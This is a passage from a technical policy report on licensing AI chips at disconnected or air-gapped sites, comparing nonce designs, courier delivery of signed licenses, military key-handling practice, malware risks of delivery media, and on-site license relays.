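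### Nonces the authority can predict

Petrie describes an alternative block that forms each nonce by joining its permanent ID to a counter, rather than generating it at random. The counter rises by one whenever the block uses a license, so block 4,071 might produce "4071-12" and then "4071-13". He suggests this because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound, and he doesn't discuss what it would mean for disconnected sites. But anyone who knows the block's ID and current count can work out all its future nonces. The authority could sign licenses for those nonces in advance, and the site wouldn't need to send anything out.

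Each license uses up one bit of permanent memory called an antifuse, a tiny link that a high-voltage pulse closes for good. Petrie calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits per block would be enough for daily licenses over five years. That period has 1,826 days, which leaves about 170 bits for restarts. A chip with 1,000 blocks would need 2 million bits. The high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might disable it, so the block should confirm that it has recorded a license before granting the allowance.

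Existing chips, with perhaps tens or hundreds of free fuse bits, have far less room. The number of free bits determines how long each license has to last if the memory is to survive five years of continuous use:

| Free one-time bits | Shortest average license over five years |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 300 | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours |

Restarts make these figures worse. Suppose a chip with 100 free bits runs on 18-day licenses and restarts once a month for maintenance. Each month it finishes one license and loses the rest of a second when it restarts. At two licenses a month, it burns its last bit after four years and two months. Licenses slightly longer than a month would use only 60 bits in five years, but the authority would have to accept a longer exposure window.

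O'Gara and colleagues think burning fuses one by one is probably practical only for infrequent events, such as license activations. Rewritable memory can also limit the number of updates. Intel's On Demand processors kept their licenses in memory that tolerated a limited number of updates, and set a warning flag at 50%, 75% and 90% of that limit.

Predictable nonces also let a site hoard licenses. When every license depends on a new random nonce, the authority decides each round whether to renew. If it signs a year of licenses in advance, it can't take them back, and a site could save them for a time when the authority wants it to stop.

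Petrie recommends building several types of block into each chip, so that no single flaw defeats them all. This is a problem for a disconnected site, because if even a few essential blocks use random nonces, the chip can't run until those nonces have left the site and the licenses have come back. A chip for air-gapped use would need counter-based blocks throughout, which would reduce the variety. It would also be more attractive to smugglers than the ordinary version, because it could run on stored licenses.

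The table below compares the designs for 10,000 chips. The second row is based on a 16-byte ID and a 16-byte nonce from each chip, and the last two rows are based on 1,000 blocks per chip.

| Design | Out of the site per renewal | Into the site | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered licenses (2024) | Nothing | 1 MB | Chip takes the next stored license |
| Random request at start-up (2024 fallback) | 320 kB | 1 MB | Chip needs a new exchange |
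| Security blocks with random nonces (2025) | 160 MB | 640 MB | Chip needs a new exchange |
| Security blocks with counters (2025 variant) | Nothing | 640 MB | Blocks take the next stored licenses |

### What a restart costs

In the 2025 design, as in the 2024 one, a chip that powers off loses the rest of its current license. With numbered licenses, the chip loads the next license file from its store and resumes within moments.

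With random nonces, the chip can do nothing until its nonce has been sent out and a matching license has come back. A power cut while a courier is traveling wastes the trip, because the blocks generate new nonces when the power returns and the courier's licenses match only the old ones.

If each chip restarts once every 100 days on average and an exchange takes a week, about 650 chips in a cluster of 10,000 would be waiting for licenses at any moment. A site-wide power failure would stop all 10,000 for a week.

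Starting from zero after a power loss does protect against theft. A thief who unplugs a chip with random-nonce blocks can't run it afterward, however much allowance it had left. A chip that uses numbered licenses would keep working for a thief who also copied its stored files. This may be the best argument for random nonces if the authority worries mainly about theft. The argument is weaker if the worry is that a government will keep its own data center running after the authority has told it to stop, because those chips never lose power.

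In one of Petrie's variants, restarts also weaken security, because each one uses up a license. This variant avoids relying on cryptography by having each block share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and every license reveals 50 of them. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years. Monthly renewals use 60, which leaves about 40 for restarts. After 100 licenses, half the secret bits could be exposed, and an attacker would need roughly a year of guessing to forge a license.

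O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that keeps its value when the power goes off, which could remove much of the burden of restarting. The chip would save the count to flash memory only about once an hour, because more frequent writing could wear the memory out. A capacitor would hold enough charge for one last save during a power failure. In a version without the capacitor, the chip would round the count up each time it starts. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power just before every hourly save and run the chip without adding to the count.

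A counter of this type could support a simpler license. The authority could permit the chip to run until its lifetime total reached a stated number, instead of granting another 10^15 clock cycles. The owner would gain nothing by using the same license twice, so the chip wouldn't have to burn a fuse for each license. The owner would lose at most an hour or so of allowance in a restart, and no nonce would have to leave the site. O'Gara and colleagues suggest comparing a lifetime count with a limit but don't develop the idea for disconnected sites. This approach would need rewritable memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Petrie left such memory out of his 2024 design because he wanted to use existing chips.

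### What the authority can't know without attestation

If a site only receives licenses and reports nothing back, the authority can't tell whether it is using them or hoarding them. A chip that gets 54 of the example licenses from Petrie (2024) in a year and sits idle half the time can end the year with 27 left over, enough for about six months of work. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators could require signed reports from the chips showing that they have used their earlier ones.

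A bigger gap is that, without reports, the authority can't tell whether a chip is running the licensing firmware. After installing the update, the owner has to advance the chip's rollback counter, and Petrie says it is important to verify afterwards that the counter has moved. A chip still running the old firmware needs no license, so the authority could send files for years to a site that didn't need them. For chips already inside isolated sites, attestation therefore deserves a higher priority than the "medium" Petrie gives it. It matters less for new chips, since the manufacturer can set the counter at the factory.

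With random-nonce blocks, the authority receives a nonce at every renewal but may learn little from it. In Petrie's main 2025 design, the nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it, and the blocks hold no secret key for signing. The authority could therefore limit how many chips it licensed but couldn't tell which ones they were. An owner approved for 10,000 chips could leave 500 switched off and submit nonces from 500 smuggled chips instead. To prevent this, the authority would need either a signed report from the chip as well as the nonce, or counter-based blocks, whose nonces contain an ID.

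A useful report would need only the device ID, the number of the last license used, the firmware version and a signature. At roughly 100 bytes each, the reports from a 10,000-chip cluster would total about a megabyte. The authority could skip the challenge it would normally send in first to stop a site from submitting an old report. License numbers and minimum firmware versions only go up, so an old report could only make the site look worse.

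Much of the technology for this exists in Intel's processors. Intel On Demand could read out one certificate listing a processor's licenses and another recording its use, and the processor could sign hashes of both. The component that requested the signature was in the same computer, so an isolated site could run the whole exchange internally and release only the result.

The site would still have to decide whether to release even that much. This type of signature can hide data, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that mechanisms like these might give spies new ways to reach secret government and military information. They recommend that chips disclose information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. An owner who has to approve each report can also refuse, and the authority would then have to decide whether to keep sending licenses.

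## Carrying licenses to the site by hand

A cluster with no connection at all gets new licenses only if somebody brings them. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), a paper on AI systems that run outside the cloud, uses "air-gapped" only for such sites and classifies a site with a permanently installed data diode as less isolated.

Five licensing proposals include hand delivery, but each gives it a sentence or less. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart have the license arrive on a physical drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for physical media and for renewal requests handled by people instead of machines. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects military and other isolated installations to renew whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. *Technical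 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on pairing AI chips with a secure supervising processor, allows the license to arrive through any channel. Petrie (2025) treats carrying storage devices back and forth as an emergency measure for a broken link. None of the five works out who would carry the media, how long the trip would take or what it would cost.

Software companies already license isolated customers this way. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes a procedure in which the isolated system produces a usage report, and staff transfer it to an internet-connected machine, submit it to F5, and bring back a license file. VMware describes a similar process for Nvidia's license server on private networks, which requires someone to download licenses from a web portal and upload them by hand. These examples show that the routine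 is workable, but not that it would work against an owner who wanted to cheat, because these customers want to stay on good terms with their supplier.

### One delivery from start to finish

Suppose an air-gapped government cluster has 10,000 chips that use Petrie's numbered licenses, each lasting 6.8 days, and a courier comes once a month. Each delivery has to contain five licenses per chip, or 50,000 files totaling 4.8 megabytes. No country runs such a system, but the proposals imply roughly the following sequence.

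The site starts by sending the authority a list of device IDs. With numbered licenses, it has to send a new list only when chips arrive or leave. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that the site could also state the owner, the purpose and the location. The authority can check the IDs against the manufacturer's records, but it has to rely on what the site says about the purpose and location unless somebody inspects. The site has to trust the authority to keep the list confidential.

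The authority then decides whether to renew. Petrie would keep this decision away from chipmakers, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Gomes wants a tamper-evident log of every license, open to independent audit, so that an authority couldn't quietly favor anyone. For a secret site, the log would have to hide the device IDs and the number of licenses, or be open only to cleared auditors.

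A dishonest insider could do the most damage at the signing stage. Petrie (2025) recommends splitting control of the private key among several parties and keeping the key in a hardware security module, a hardened device that signs files without revealing the key. Using separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit the harm from a theft. Petrie also wants encrypted backups in several places, because the chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key.

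Next, a clerk writes the batch to a disc. Chips reject altered licenses, but the site still has to trust the clerk and the clerk's computer not to add anything harmful to the disc. Sending a second copy separately costs little and protects against a scratched or lost disc.

Delivering the licenses on time matters more than keeping them secret. Each license works in only one chip, and all 10,000 chips are in a locked hall, so a stolen disc is of little use to anyone who hasn't also stolen the chips. The thief would learn the device IDs, and from them the size of the cluster, but a site that wants to hide this information could ask the authority to encrypt the batch. A lost or late disc could halt the cluster, which would waste $480,000 a day if an hour on one chip is worth $2.

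At the boundary, staff put the courier's disc into the checking station, which copies the valid licenses to a fresh disc. The courier's disc stays at the boundary. The site has to trust the station's software and the people who run it.

Operators, or a relay inside the site, then load the licenses in numerical order, since a chip can't use a lower-numbered license after a higher one. If someone gave every chip its fifth license first, the other four would become worthless and the cluster would lose 27 days of running time, even though all the files were genuine. The authority could safely replace the lost licenses only if it had signed reports from the chips showing that they had already used number five. Without those reports, it couldn't tell the site's request from an attempt to hoard licenses. It is therefore sensible to require two people for loading.

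Finally, the site confirms receipt by telephone or sends a signed form back with the courier. The receipt shows only that a disc arrived.

### How armed forces deliver cryptographic keys

The closest working practice is the delivery of cryptographic keys to military units, whose radios and network encryption devices need new keys at set intervals. According to the Department of the Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), central facilities in Maryland generate the keys, and a trained account manager in each unit receives, stores and distributes them. An account that holds Top Secret material needs a manager and at least three alternates, partly so that two people are always available to act together. The U.S. Air Force (1997) also sets two-person procedures for all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them.

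The Army tracks its most tightly controlled items by serial number. Account managers count them every six months and reconcile the result with a central office, and auditors visit each account every two years. Whoever receives a key signs for it, and the record lists the issuer, the recipient and the key's validity period.

The Defense Courier Division carries keys that have to travel physically, mostly on regularly scheduled missions. A unit that can't wait for the next mission can request a special shipment, but it has to pay for the shipment and may have to meet the courier at an agreed place. Inside the unit, soldiers load keys with a fill device, a portable machine that stores keys, transfers them to the equipment and records each transaction. The manual warns operators not to attach USB devices to the fill device while an unencrypted key is passing through it.

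An authority could copy the accounting, the fill device and the two classes of courier service almost directly. A fill device for AI chips could hold one site's licenses, dispense them in the right order and record which chip received each license.

Much of the rest exists because keys are secret. Anyone who copies a key may be able to read the messages it protects, and the owner may never find out. *Techniques for Communications Security* therefore requires staff to destroy unencrypted copies of a key within 12 hours of its replacement. *EKMS-1E* (2017), the manual for US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard accounts, warns that breaking its rules could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws. A license needs none of this protection, so a courier without a security clearance could hand the disc over at the gate.

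The Army's rules for encrypted keys are closer to what licenses would need. A unit first receives a transfer key, which is used only to protect other keys in transit and usually lasts three months or a year. The account manager can then encrypt further keys with it and send them on an optical disc or by email over the military's Secret network. The Department of the Army doesn't class an encrypted key as cryptographic material until someone decrypts it, and the recipient doesn't have to account for the encrypted package afterward. So even an organization with strict rules relaxes them when a stolen copy would be useless.

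A late delivery disrupts the military system less than it would disrupt a chip. If the next key hasn't arrived, the officer responsible can approve an extension, and the radio operators keep using the old one. A chip can't act on a telephone call, so a licensing authority could grant an extension only by getting another signed file to the site. Gomes would reduce the disruption by having a missed check-in restrict what the hardware can do instead of shutting it down at once.

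The Army now distributes keys mainly electronically. According to the manual, sending them over a network saves time and avoids physical deliveries to dangerous or remote places. The Army prefers this method even though it already has a worldwide courier service, which is fairly strong evidence against relying on couriers where there is any alternative.

### Malware on the delivery disc

Monthly deliveries would bring outside media into an isolated network on a schedule that an attacker could learn. US military networks were infected in 2008 when someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, according to a 2010 account by William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense. The malware spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems, and Lynn attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. When the Pentagon relaxed its ban on flash drives in 2010,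 it allowed only drives that the government had bought and inventoried.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. Nobody has publicly established exactly how it got in, but it could spread on flash drives. One version used a Windows flaw that ran the malware as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. Some of its components carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

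The signature on a license does not protect against this type of attack. A disc could hold 50,000 genuine licenses and one additional file that attacks the checking station. The authority would also be an unusually attractive target, because its discs would go to every air-gapped cluster it licensed. An attacker who infected the computer that writes the discs could reach weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies once a month. That computer should have no network connection and do no other work.

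Write-once optical discs are safer than flash drives because they have no processor. A flash drive contains a small one, which an attacker can reprogram to imitate a keyboard and type commands into the computer. The site should also destroy each disc instead of returning it, because a returned disc can carry secrets out. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents onto rewritable discs in Iraq and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010.

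A fixed file format removes much of the remaining risk, because the checking station can read the disc as a plain sequence of 96-byte records and ignore file names, folders and icons. Stuxnet could run when someone viewed a drive because Windows displayed an icon, and this station would never display one.

For small sites, the authority could print the licenses. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, enough for 30 licenses. A containerized data center with 500 chips would need 84 codes for a month's supply, which would fit in a booklet. The 10,000-chip cluster would need 1,667, so a scanner with a paper feeder would help. Including only the signatures would cut the number of codes by about a third, because the site already has the device IDs, the next license numbers and the standard allowance. Petrie's 2025 design, with a thousand separate licenses per chip, would take more than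 200,000 codes for a single renewal. Printed codes can't run by themselves, as a file on a flash drive might, but a flaw in the scanning software could still let an attacker in.

Firmware is harder to deliver safely than licenses. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each license sets the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so the authority can force an update by raising that minimum. The courier would then have to bring executable code, and checking its length and signature can't show that it is harmless. Stuxnet, for example, used stolen signing keys. A site could accept firmware only in separate, less frequent deliveries and test it on a few spare chips first. The authority would then have to announce a new minimum version months ahead, and a chip with a known flaw could keep running in the meantime.

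The risk added by the deliveries depends on what the site already lets in. One more disc, especially one with such a simple format, would add little risk at a laboratory that imports data and software updates every week. For a data center with fixed software and almost no physical inputs, the license disc might be the only thing that regularly comes in from outside.

### A timetable for one site

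The durations below are assumed for the 10,000-chip cluster, with a courier that runs once a week and a disc that has just missed it.

| Step | Work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Site prepares the device list | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Security staff review the list for release | 2 hours | 5 days |
| Authority decides | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Authority signs the licenses and writes the discs | 1 hour | 1 day |
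| Disc waits for the next courier | None | 7 days |
| Courier travels to the site | 8 hours | 1 day |
| Site checks the disc | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Operators load the licenses | 1 hour | 1 day |
| **Total** | **16 hours** | **20 days** |

The wait for a courier is the longest delay, followed by the security review. Signing the whole batch adds very little time, since a machine that makes 10,000 signatures a second would finish in five seconds.

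With numbered licenses, most renewals would skip the first two steps because the authority would already have the list. If the authority also decided before each month's signing day, the remaining steps would take 11 days, or four with a special courier.

Licenses that depend on a nonce would take the full 20 days every time. If each chip restarts once every 100 days on average, about 1,800 of the 10,000 chips would need a new exchange before the disc arrived. Petrie is right to treat hand delivery as an emergency measure for that design.

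A predictable process doesn't stop the chips even if it takes 20 days, because the authority can prepare next month's batch while the cluster works through this month's. An unexpected delay could stop them. Five licenses last 34 days, which leaves three to four days to spare in an average month. Restarting the whole cluster forfeits 3.4 days of license time on average, which would use up most of that margin. If the disc then missed the weekly courier, the cluster would stand idle for almost seven days, costing about $3.3 million. A special courier or a few spare licenses would cost far less.

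However, spare licenses would lengthen the exposure window. The authority can recall the delivery only until the courier hands over the disc. After that, the site has at least 34 days of running time that nobody outside it can cancel.

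## License servers inside the disconnected site

Once a batch of licenses is inside a site, each file has to reach the right chip, in the right order, when the chip needs it. For 10,000 chips using Petrie's example license, that means about 1,470 files a day, or one a minute. Staff could load a few dozen chips by hand, but a large cluster would need a relay on its internal network.

There are two kinds of relay, and software companies call both license servers. A storing relay holds licenses that the authority signed outside the site, and can only pass them on. A signing relay has its own signing key and makes new licenses at the site, within limits the authority sets.

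The licensing proposals don't seem to describe either kind inside a site. The closest is Petrie's 2024 suggestion that chip manufacturers distribute licenses that the regulator has signed. A storing relay would extend this arrangement into the site, but a signing relay would depart from it, because a machine in the owner's building would also approve licenses. Anyone designing one would have to work from the chips Petrie describes and commercial license servers.

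### A relay that only stores licenses

A storing relay can be any ordinary server. It needs the authority's public key, so it can discard damaged files, and a list showing where each chip is on the network. It holds no secrets, so the authority doesn't have to enroll it or even know it exists.

Staff refill the relay by copying in a new batch of licenses. The relay checks the signatures, drops duplicates and sorts the files by device ID and license number. It then gives each chip its lowest-numbered unused license. If every chip keeps two unused licenses in its own memory, the relay can be out of service for almost two weeks before any chip stops, though restarts would shorten that time.

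Replacing a broken chip is harder, because its licenses won't work in any other chip. Cisco, which makes network equipment, has a similar problem with the licenses it reserves for single devices on isolated networks. To free one for another device, an engineer generates a code on the old device and enters it in Cisco's system (Cisco, *How to Obtain the Reservation Return Code*), but a dead AI chip couldn't generate a code.

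The authority could instead list spare chips in advance and sign three licenses for each. Three licenses last about 20 days, the time the hand-delivery timetable allows for a new device list to go out and new licenses to come back. The authority should sign more for a spare only after the site reports that it is in use. Otherwise the site would gradually build up a hidden stock of running time on its unused spares.

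If the relay fails, staff can load the same batch onto another server. Even an old backup is safe to use, because the chips record which licenses they have used and reject repeats. The relay's log has little value in an audit because the owner could edit it, so signed reports from the chips would be better evidence.

A storing relay can't help random-nonce chips, whose licenses nobody can sign in advance.

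### A relay that signs licenses

Random-nonce chips are the main reason to consider a signing relay, because the relay would keep the whole exchange of nonces and licenses inside the site.

Cisco's on-site license manager shows how enrollment could work. According to a Cisco security white paper, the manager sends Cisco a registration file containing certificate requests, which Cisco signs. The products that use the manager have Cisco's root certificate built in, so they can verify that Cisco authorized the manager whose signature they receive.

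A license authority could create a key in a similar way inside a hardware security module, on its own premises. It would sign a delegation, a file stating what the module may do, and ship the sealed module to the site. No new data would have to leave the site. The chip would then check two signatures, the authority's on the delegation and the relay's on the license. Petrie's security blocks check only one, so they would need extra logic. Giving the relay the private key that matches the public key built into the chips would avoid that work, but it would be a serious mistake because nobody could replace the public key in the circuitry if the private key leaked.

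The relay would issue a license as follows:

1. The chip sends its nonce and device ID, with a signed report showing that both come from that chip.
2. The module checks that the device is on its list and that enough of its quota remains.
3. The module deducts the new license from the quota and adds an entry to its log.
4. It signs the license and returns it with a copy of the delegation.
5. The chip checks both signatures and the nonce, then adds the allowance to its meter.

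Without the signed report, the owner could bring nonces from smuggled chips into the site and carry the licenses back out. The report never has to leave the site, so it raises fewer secrecy problems than one sent to the authority would.

A refill is much smaller than a batch of licenses. If the list of chips hasn't changed, a new delegation needs only a fingerprint of that list, a few numbers, the relay's public key and a signature. Together these take about 200 bytes, which fits in one QR code. Replacing a chip is also easier, because spares can be on the list without using any quota until somebody installs them.

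A signing relay can also issue shorter licenses. If each license lasts a day, a restart wastes half a day of allowance on average, compared with 3.4 days for Petrie's example license. NVIDIA's on-site license service for its graphics software similarly combines long and short periods. The file a customer uploads to the server is valid for up to three years, according to NVIDIA, while each computer's lease lasts one day by default. Customers can set the lease from ten minutes to seven days, according to a blog post by an administrator (terenceluk, 2021).

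Recovery from a power failure would still take time. With 1,000 security blocks on each of 10,000 chips, the relay would have to sign 10 million licenses before the whole cluster could run. A module that makes 1,000 signatures a second would need almost three hours.

### When a signing relay fails

With one-day licenses, all the chips would stop within about a day of the relay breaking down. NVIDIA lets customers link as many as nine license servers, so that another takes over if one fails. Copying a signing relay is riskier, because two modules that each held the full quota would give the site twice its allowance. The authority could give each module half the quota, but if one failed, the site would lose that module's remaining share until a new delegation arrived.

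Backups are also risky. In the manual for its on-site manager, Cisco (2016) warns that license counts may no longer match after an administrator restores the server from an earlier snapshot. The system then requests a complete new set of data. Cisco treats this as a bookkeeping problem, but the owner of a signing relay could deliberately restore last month's state to get back last month's quota. The count therefore has to be kept in module hardware that prevents rollback, rather than in a database or a virtual machine.

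Software faults can also stop compliant customers from using their devices. Cisco reports that some versions of its license manager issued certificates that lasted 90 days instead of a year. Affected devices could lose their license early, and some needed a reboot to recover. NVIDIA found an older fault, since fixed, that kept computers from renewing existing leases after a customer moved the license service to a new server. An isolated site would need a tested spare module, since a repair from outside could take weeks.

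### What the delegation should contain

A delegation should specify the chips, the total allowance, a serial number and an expiry. The table also includes the relay's public key and an optional limit for each chip. Chips can check some of these limits themselves, but enforcing the others depends entirely on the relay.

| Field | Purpose | Can the chip check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay's public key | Shows which relay may sign | Yes |
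| List of device IDs | Keeps other chips from using the relay | Yes, if it has a fixed ID |
| Total allowance | Limits the cluster's total work | No, because it sees only its own licenses |
| Limit for each chip | Stops the owner concentrating the quota on a few chips | Only if it keeps a permanent count |
| Serial number | Lets a new delegation replace an old one | Only if it has permanent memory |
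| End date | Stops the relay on a chosen day | Only if it has a trusted clock |

A chip can check that its ID is on the list without receiving the whole list. If the authority arranges 10,000 IDs in a hash tree and signs the root, the relay can prove that one of them is included by sending 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The end date is the hardest license field to enforce. A chip can't count time while it is off, and at an air-gapped site it usually has to get the date from one of the owner's computers. NVIDIA's software refuses a license when the client and server clocks disagree, to guard against someone setting the clock back, but an owner who controlled both could presumably set them back together.

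A quota avoids the problem by limiting work instead of time. A month's supply for the 10,000-chip cluster is 50,000 licenses of 10^15 cycles each, or 5 × 10^19 cycles. At full speed, all the chips would use this up in 34 days, but 1,000 chips could run on it for 340 days. A limit of 5 × 10^15 cycles per chip would prevent any chip from running for more than 34 days at full speed, but the owner could still save the quota and use it next year.

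The relay itself could enforce an end date. A hardware security module has room for a sealed, battery-powered clock, which the authority could set before shipping. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million would be about ten minutes off after a year. The module would stop signing after the end date, or if the battery failed. It could also limit each chip to one new license a day, so the owner couldn't draw the whole quota just before the deadline. A storing relay can't enforce these limits, because Petrie's numbered licenses stay valid until a chip uses them.

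Serial numbers help when a relay's key is stolen, because a chip that has accepted delegation 8 refuses licenses signed under delegation 7. The chip could burn one fuse bit for each delegation and rely on nonces to stop the reuse of individual licenses. At one delegation a month, 100 free bits would last more than eight years, but less than two with Petrie's example licenses. An owner who wanted to keep using delegation 7 could withhold delegation 8 from the chips, so serial numbers protect a cooperative site from a thief better than they protect the authority from the site.

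### What somebody gains by taking over a relay

An intruder who takes over the storing relay in the 10,000-chip example gets at most 50,000 licenses, which are little use without the chips. The intruder could do more harm by deleting the files or loading them in the wrong order. A dishonest owner gains nothing from the relay, since the licenses were already on site. In both cases, the stored licenses run out after 34 days of full use.

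If an attacker takes over the server around a signing relay but can't break into the module, they can request licenses for every listed chip until the quota ends. With a one-month quota, that is the same 34 days.

The designs differ most if the module's security fails. Anyone who extracts the key or resets the quota counter can license every listed chip without limit, and the authority may not notice. If the chips don't check the device list, a stolen key could also unlock smuggled chips in another country.

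A signing relay would bring back the single point of failure that Petrie designed his security blocks to remove. It would also leave the module with the owner for years, and CNAS warned that commercial security hardware isn't usually built for that.

Limits that the chips enforce would still work even if the signing relay were stolen. A chip with a permanent lifetime counter could refuse any license that would take its total above a ceiling set in the delegation, whoever had signed the license. But this chip could also run safely on a stored license, so it would hardly need a signing relay. Random-nonce chips do need one, but in Petrie's main design they have no permanent memory for a lifetime count, so they could not enforce this ceiling if the relay were stolen.

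Petrie's advice to split control of the authority's key also applies to relays. At an isolated site, each license could require signatures from two of three modules, so that one could fail without stopping the cluster. The modules should have different designs, because all three would be in the owner's building and an attack that worked on one might otherwise work on the rest. Separate relay keys for each site, combined with Petrie's separate authority keys for each batch of chips, would keep a key stolen at one site from unlocking chips elsewhere.

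Signed logs can reveal cheating afterward. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes. An inspector could collect the log on a visit and compare the allowance the authority delegated, the amount the relay logged, and the amount the chips report using. If the chips used more than the relay logged, somebody has issued licenses outside the log. At 100 bytes an entry, a year of daily licenses for 10,000 chips would take up 365 megabytes.

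Petrie also suggests that security blocks could keep their own signed log of the computations they allow. This log would be better evidence than the relay's, because someone who stole the relay's key couldn't alter it, but he leaves the idea to future work.

For chips that accept numbered licenses, a storing relay seems the better choice. It needs no trusted hardware beyond the chips, and its failures are easy to repair. A signing relay makes sense mainly for random-nonce chips, and it should have small quotas and regular visits.

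### What commercial license servers do

NVIDIA describes its on-site license service, to which customers add licenses manually, as fully disconnected from the company's licensing portal. Microsoft's key management service activates Windows on a company's own network. Microsoft's *Volume Activation in Disconnected Environments* (2009) tells customers with an air-gapped zone to put a local server inside it and activate the server by telephone.

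Cisco offers both an on-site manager and reserved licenses. To use a reserved license, staff take a request code from the isolated system to Cisco and bring back an authorization code, according to Cisco's *How to Implement Universal Permanent Licensing*. Cisco recommends the manager for sites with more than about 30 devices. F5 requires its file exchange every month.

| Product | What leaves the site | Renewal |
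|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA on-site service | The server's ID, name and description, at registration | License file lasts up to 3 years |
| Microsoft key management service | Details given by telephone to activate the local server | Each computer renews with the local server at least every 180 days |
| Cisco on-site manager | Licenses in use, quantities and device serial numbers | Every 30 days recommended; new registration after 365 |
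| Cisco permanent reservation | A request code | No routine renewal |
| F5 disconnected mode | Usage statistics, features used, the period covered and system data | Every 30 days |

Cisco lets customers leave host names and network addresses out of the reports. NVIDIA requires the least information from an air-gapped site. But even NVIDIA's requirement would be hard to apply to a secret cluster whose owner didn't want to admit it existed.

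The penalties for missing a renewal vary. According to Microsoft, a Windows computer that can't renew for 180 days gets another 30 days before it displays notifications. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes performance dropping after 20 minutes without a license and again after 24 hours. F5 gives most disconnected customers no grace period. One release of NGINX Plus, F5's web server software, stops processing traffic if it fails to report its usage to F5 or to an on-site manager, according to NGINX's *Add a license in a disconnected environment*.

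These products are designed for customers who mostly want to comply. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* requires at least 25 desktop computers or five servers for a local server to work. One key can activate six local servers, each of which can serve an unlimited number of computers. Each local server is in effect a signing relay without a quota, which a license authority couldn't safely give to a government it might want to stop.

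Cisco is stricter when export law applies. For less than 1% of its customers, mainly public bodies outside a group of countries that includes the United States and the EU, certain features need a US export authorization. Cisco's on-site license server handles ordinary licenses but can't approve these features itself. It holds the request until it next exchanges data with Cisco, and the device checks once an hour for an answer. This restriction is some evidence for caution about signing relays, although it comes from one company's product and not from any test of the relays' security.

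### Refilling a relay over an intermittent or one-way link

A ship or a remote station could refill its relay whenever it has a connection, and shouldn't wait until the stock is low. Windows computers try to renew their activation every seven days although each activation lasts 180 days, so they have about 25 chances to renew before it expires.

The exchange with a storing relay can be short: the relay sends the highest license number it holds for each chip, and the authority replies with the next licenses. A month's supply for 10,000 chips would take ten minutes over a 64-kilobit link. The authority should send one license for every chip before sending any chip a second. That way, if the connection drops a fifth of the way through, the whole cluster can run for another week. If the authority had instead sent each chip's full supply in turn, 2,000 chips would have five weeks' worth and the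 other 8,000 would have no new licenses.

A signing relay only has to receive its 200-byte delegation, so a very brief connection would be enough. The relay could also use the connection to send out a signed statement of its remaining quota, if the site permits this.

Over a one-way link, such as a data diode or a satellite broadcast, the authority has to repeat batches without confirmation that they arrived. The relay can help by alerting local staff when a license number is missing. NVIDIA's portal, which also gets no confirmation, automatically treats an air-gapped registration as complete. The customer can't download the first license file again, so NVIDIA tells customers to keep it until they have installed it. An authority using numbered licenses can safely resend them, so it wouldn't need this rule.

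Delegations can be just as safe to repeat if each new one sets the relay's remaining quota to a fixed amount instead of adding to it. A relay that receives the same serial number twice ignores the second copy, and a relay that misses a delegation can use the next one. Unused quota also can't build up in the module while the site is idle.

The owner could still record the broadcasts and withhold them from the relay, then feed them in one at a time after the authority had stopped sending. A signing relay with a trusted clock would reject the old delegations because their end dates had passed. A storing relay would have no basis for rejecting licenses saved this way, and neither would the chips.

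## Longer validity periods and reserves of stored licenses

A license stored at a disconnected site keeps a chip running when a delivery is late, but it also keeps the chip running after the authority has refused to issue more licenses. The exposure window at such a site is therefore the time left on each chip's current license plus the time covered by the license reserve, the unused valid licenses that the site holds.

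The proposals don't say how large the reserve should be. Petrie wrote in 2024 only that an authority can choose the number of licenses per chip to lighten the burden on owners "while retaining the ability to halt AI chip usage in an emergency". To pick a number, the authority would need to know how much computing it could tolerate after refusing new licenses, how often the chips restart and how late license deliveries tend to be.

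### How much computing a refusal leaves

A short formula gives the work a site could still do after a refusal:

computing left = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × exposure window

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and 40% is a plausible utilization for a well-run training job. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. They would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year.

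Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, had found 33 models above this threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the European Commission hadn't committed to updating it.

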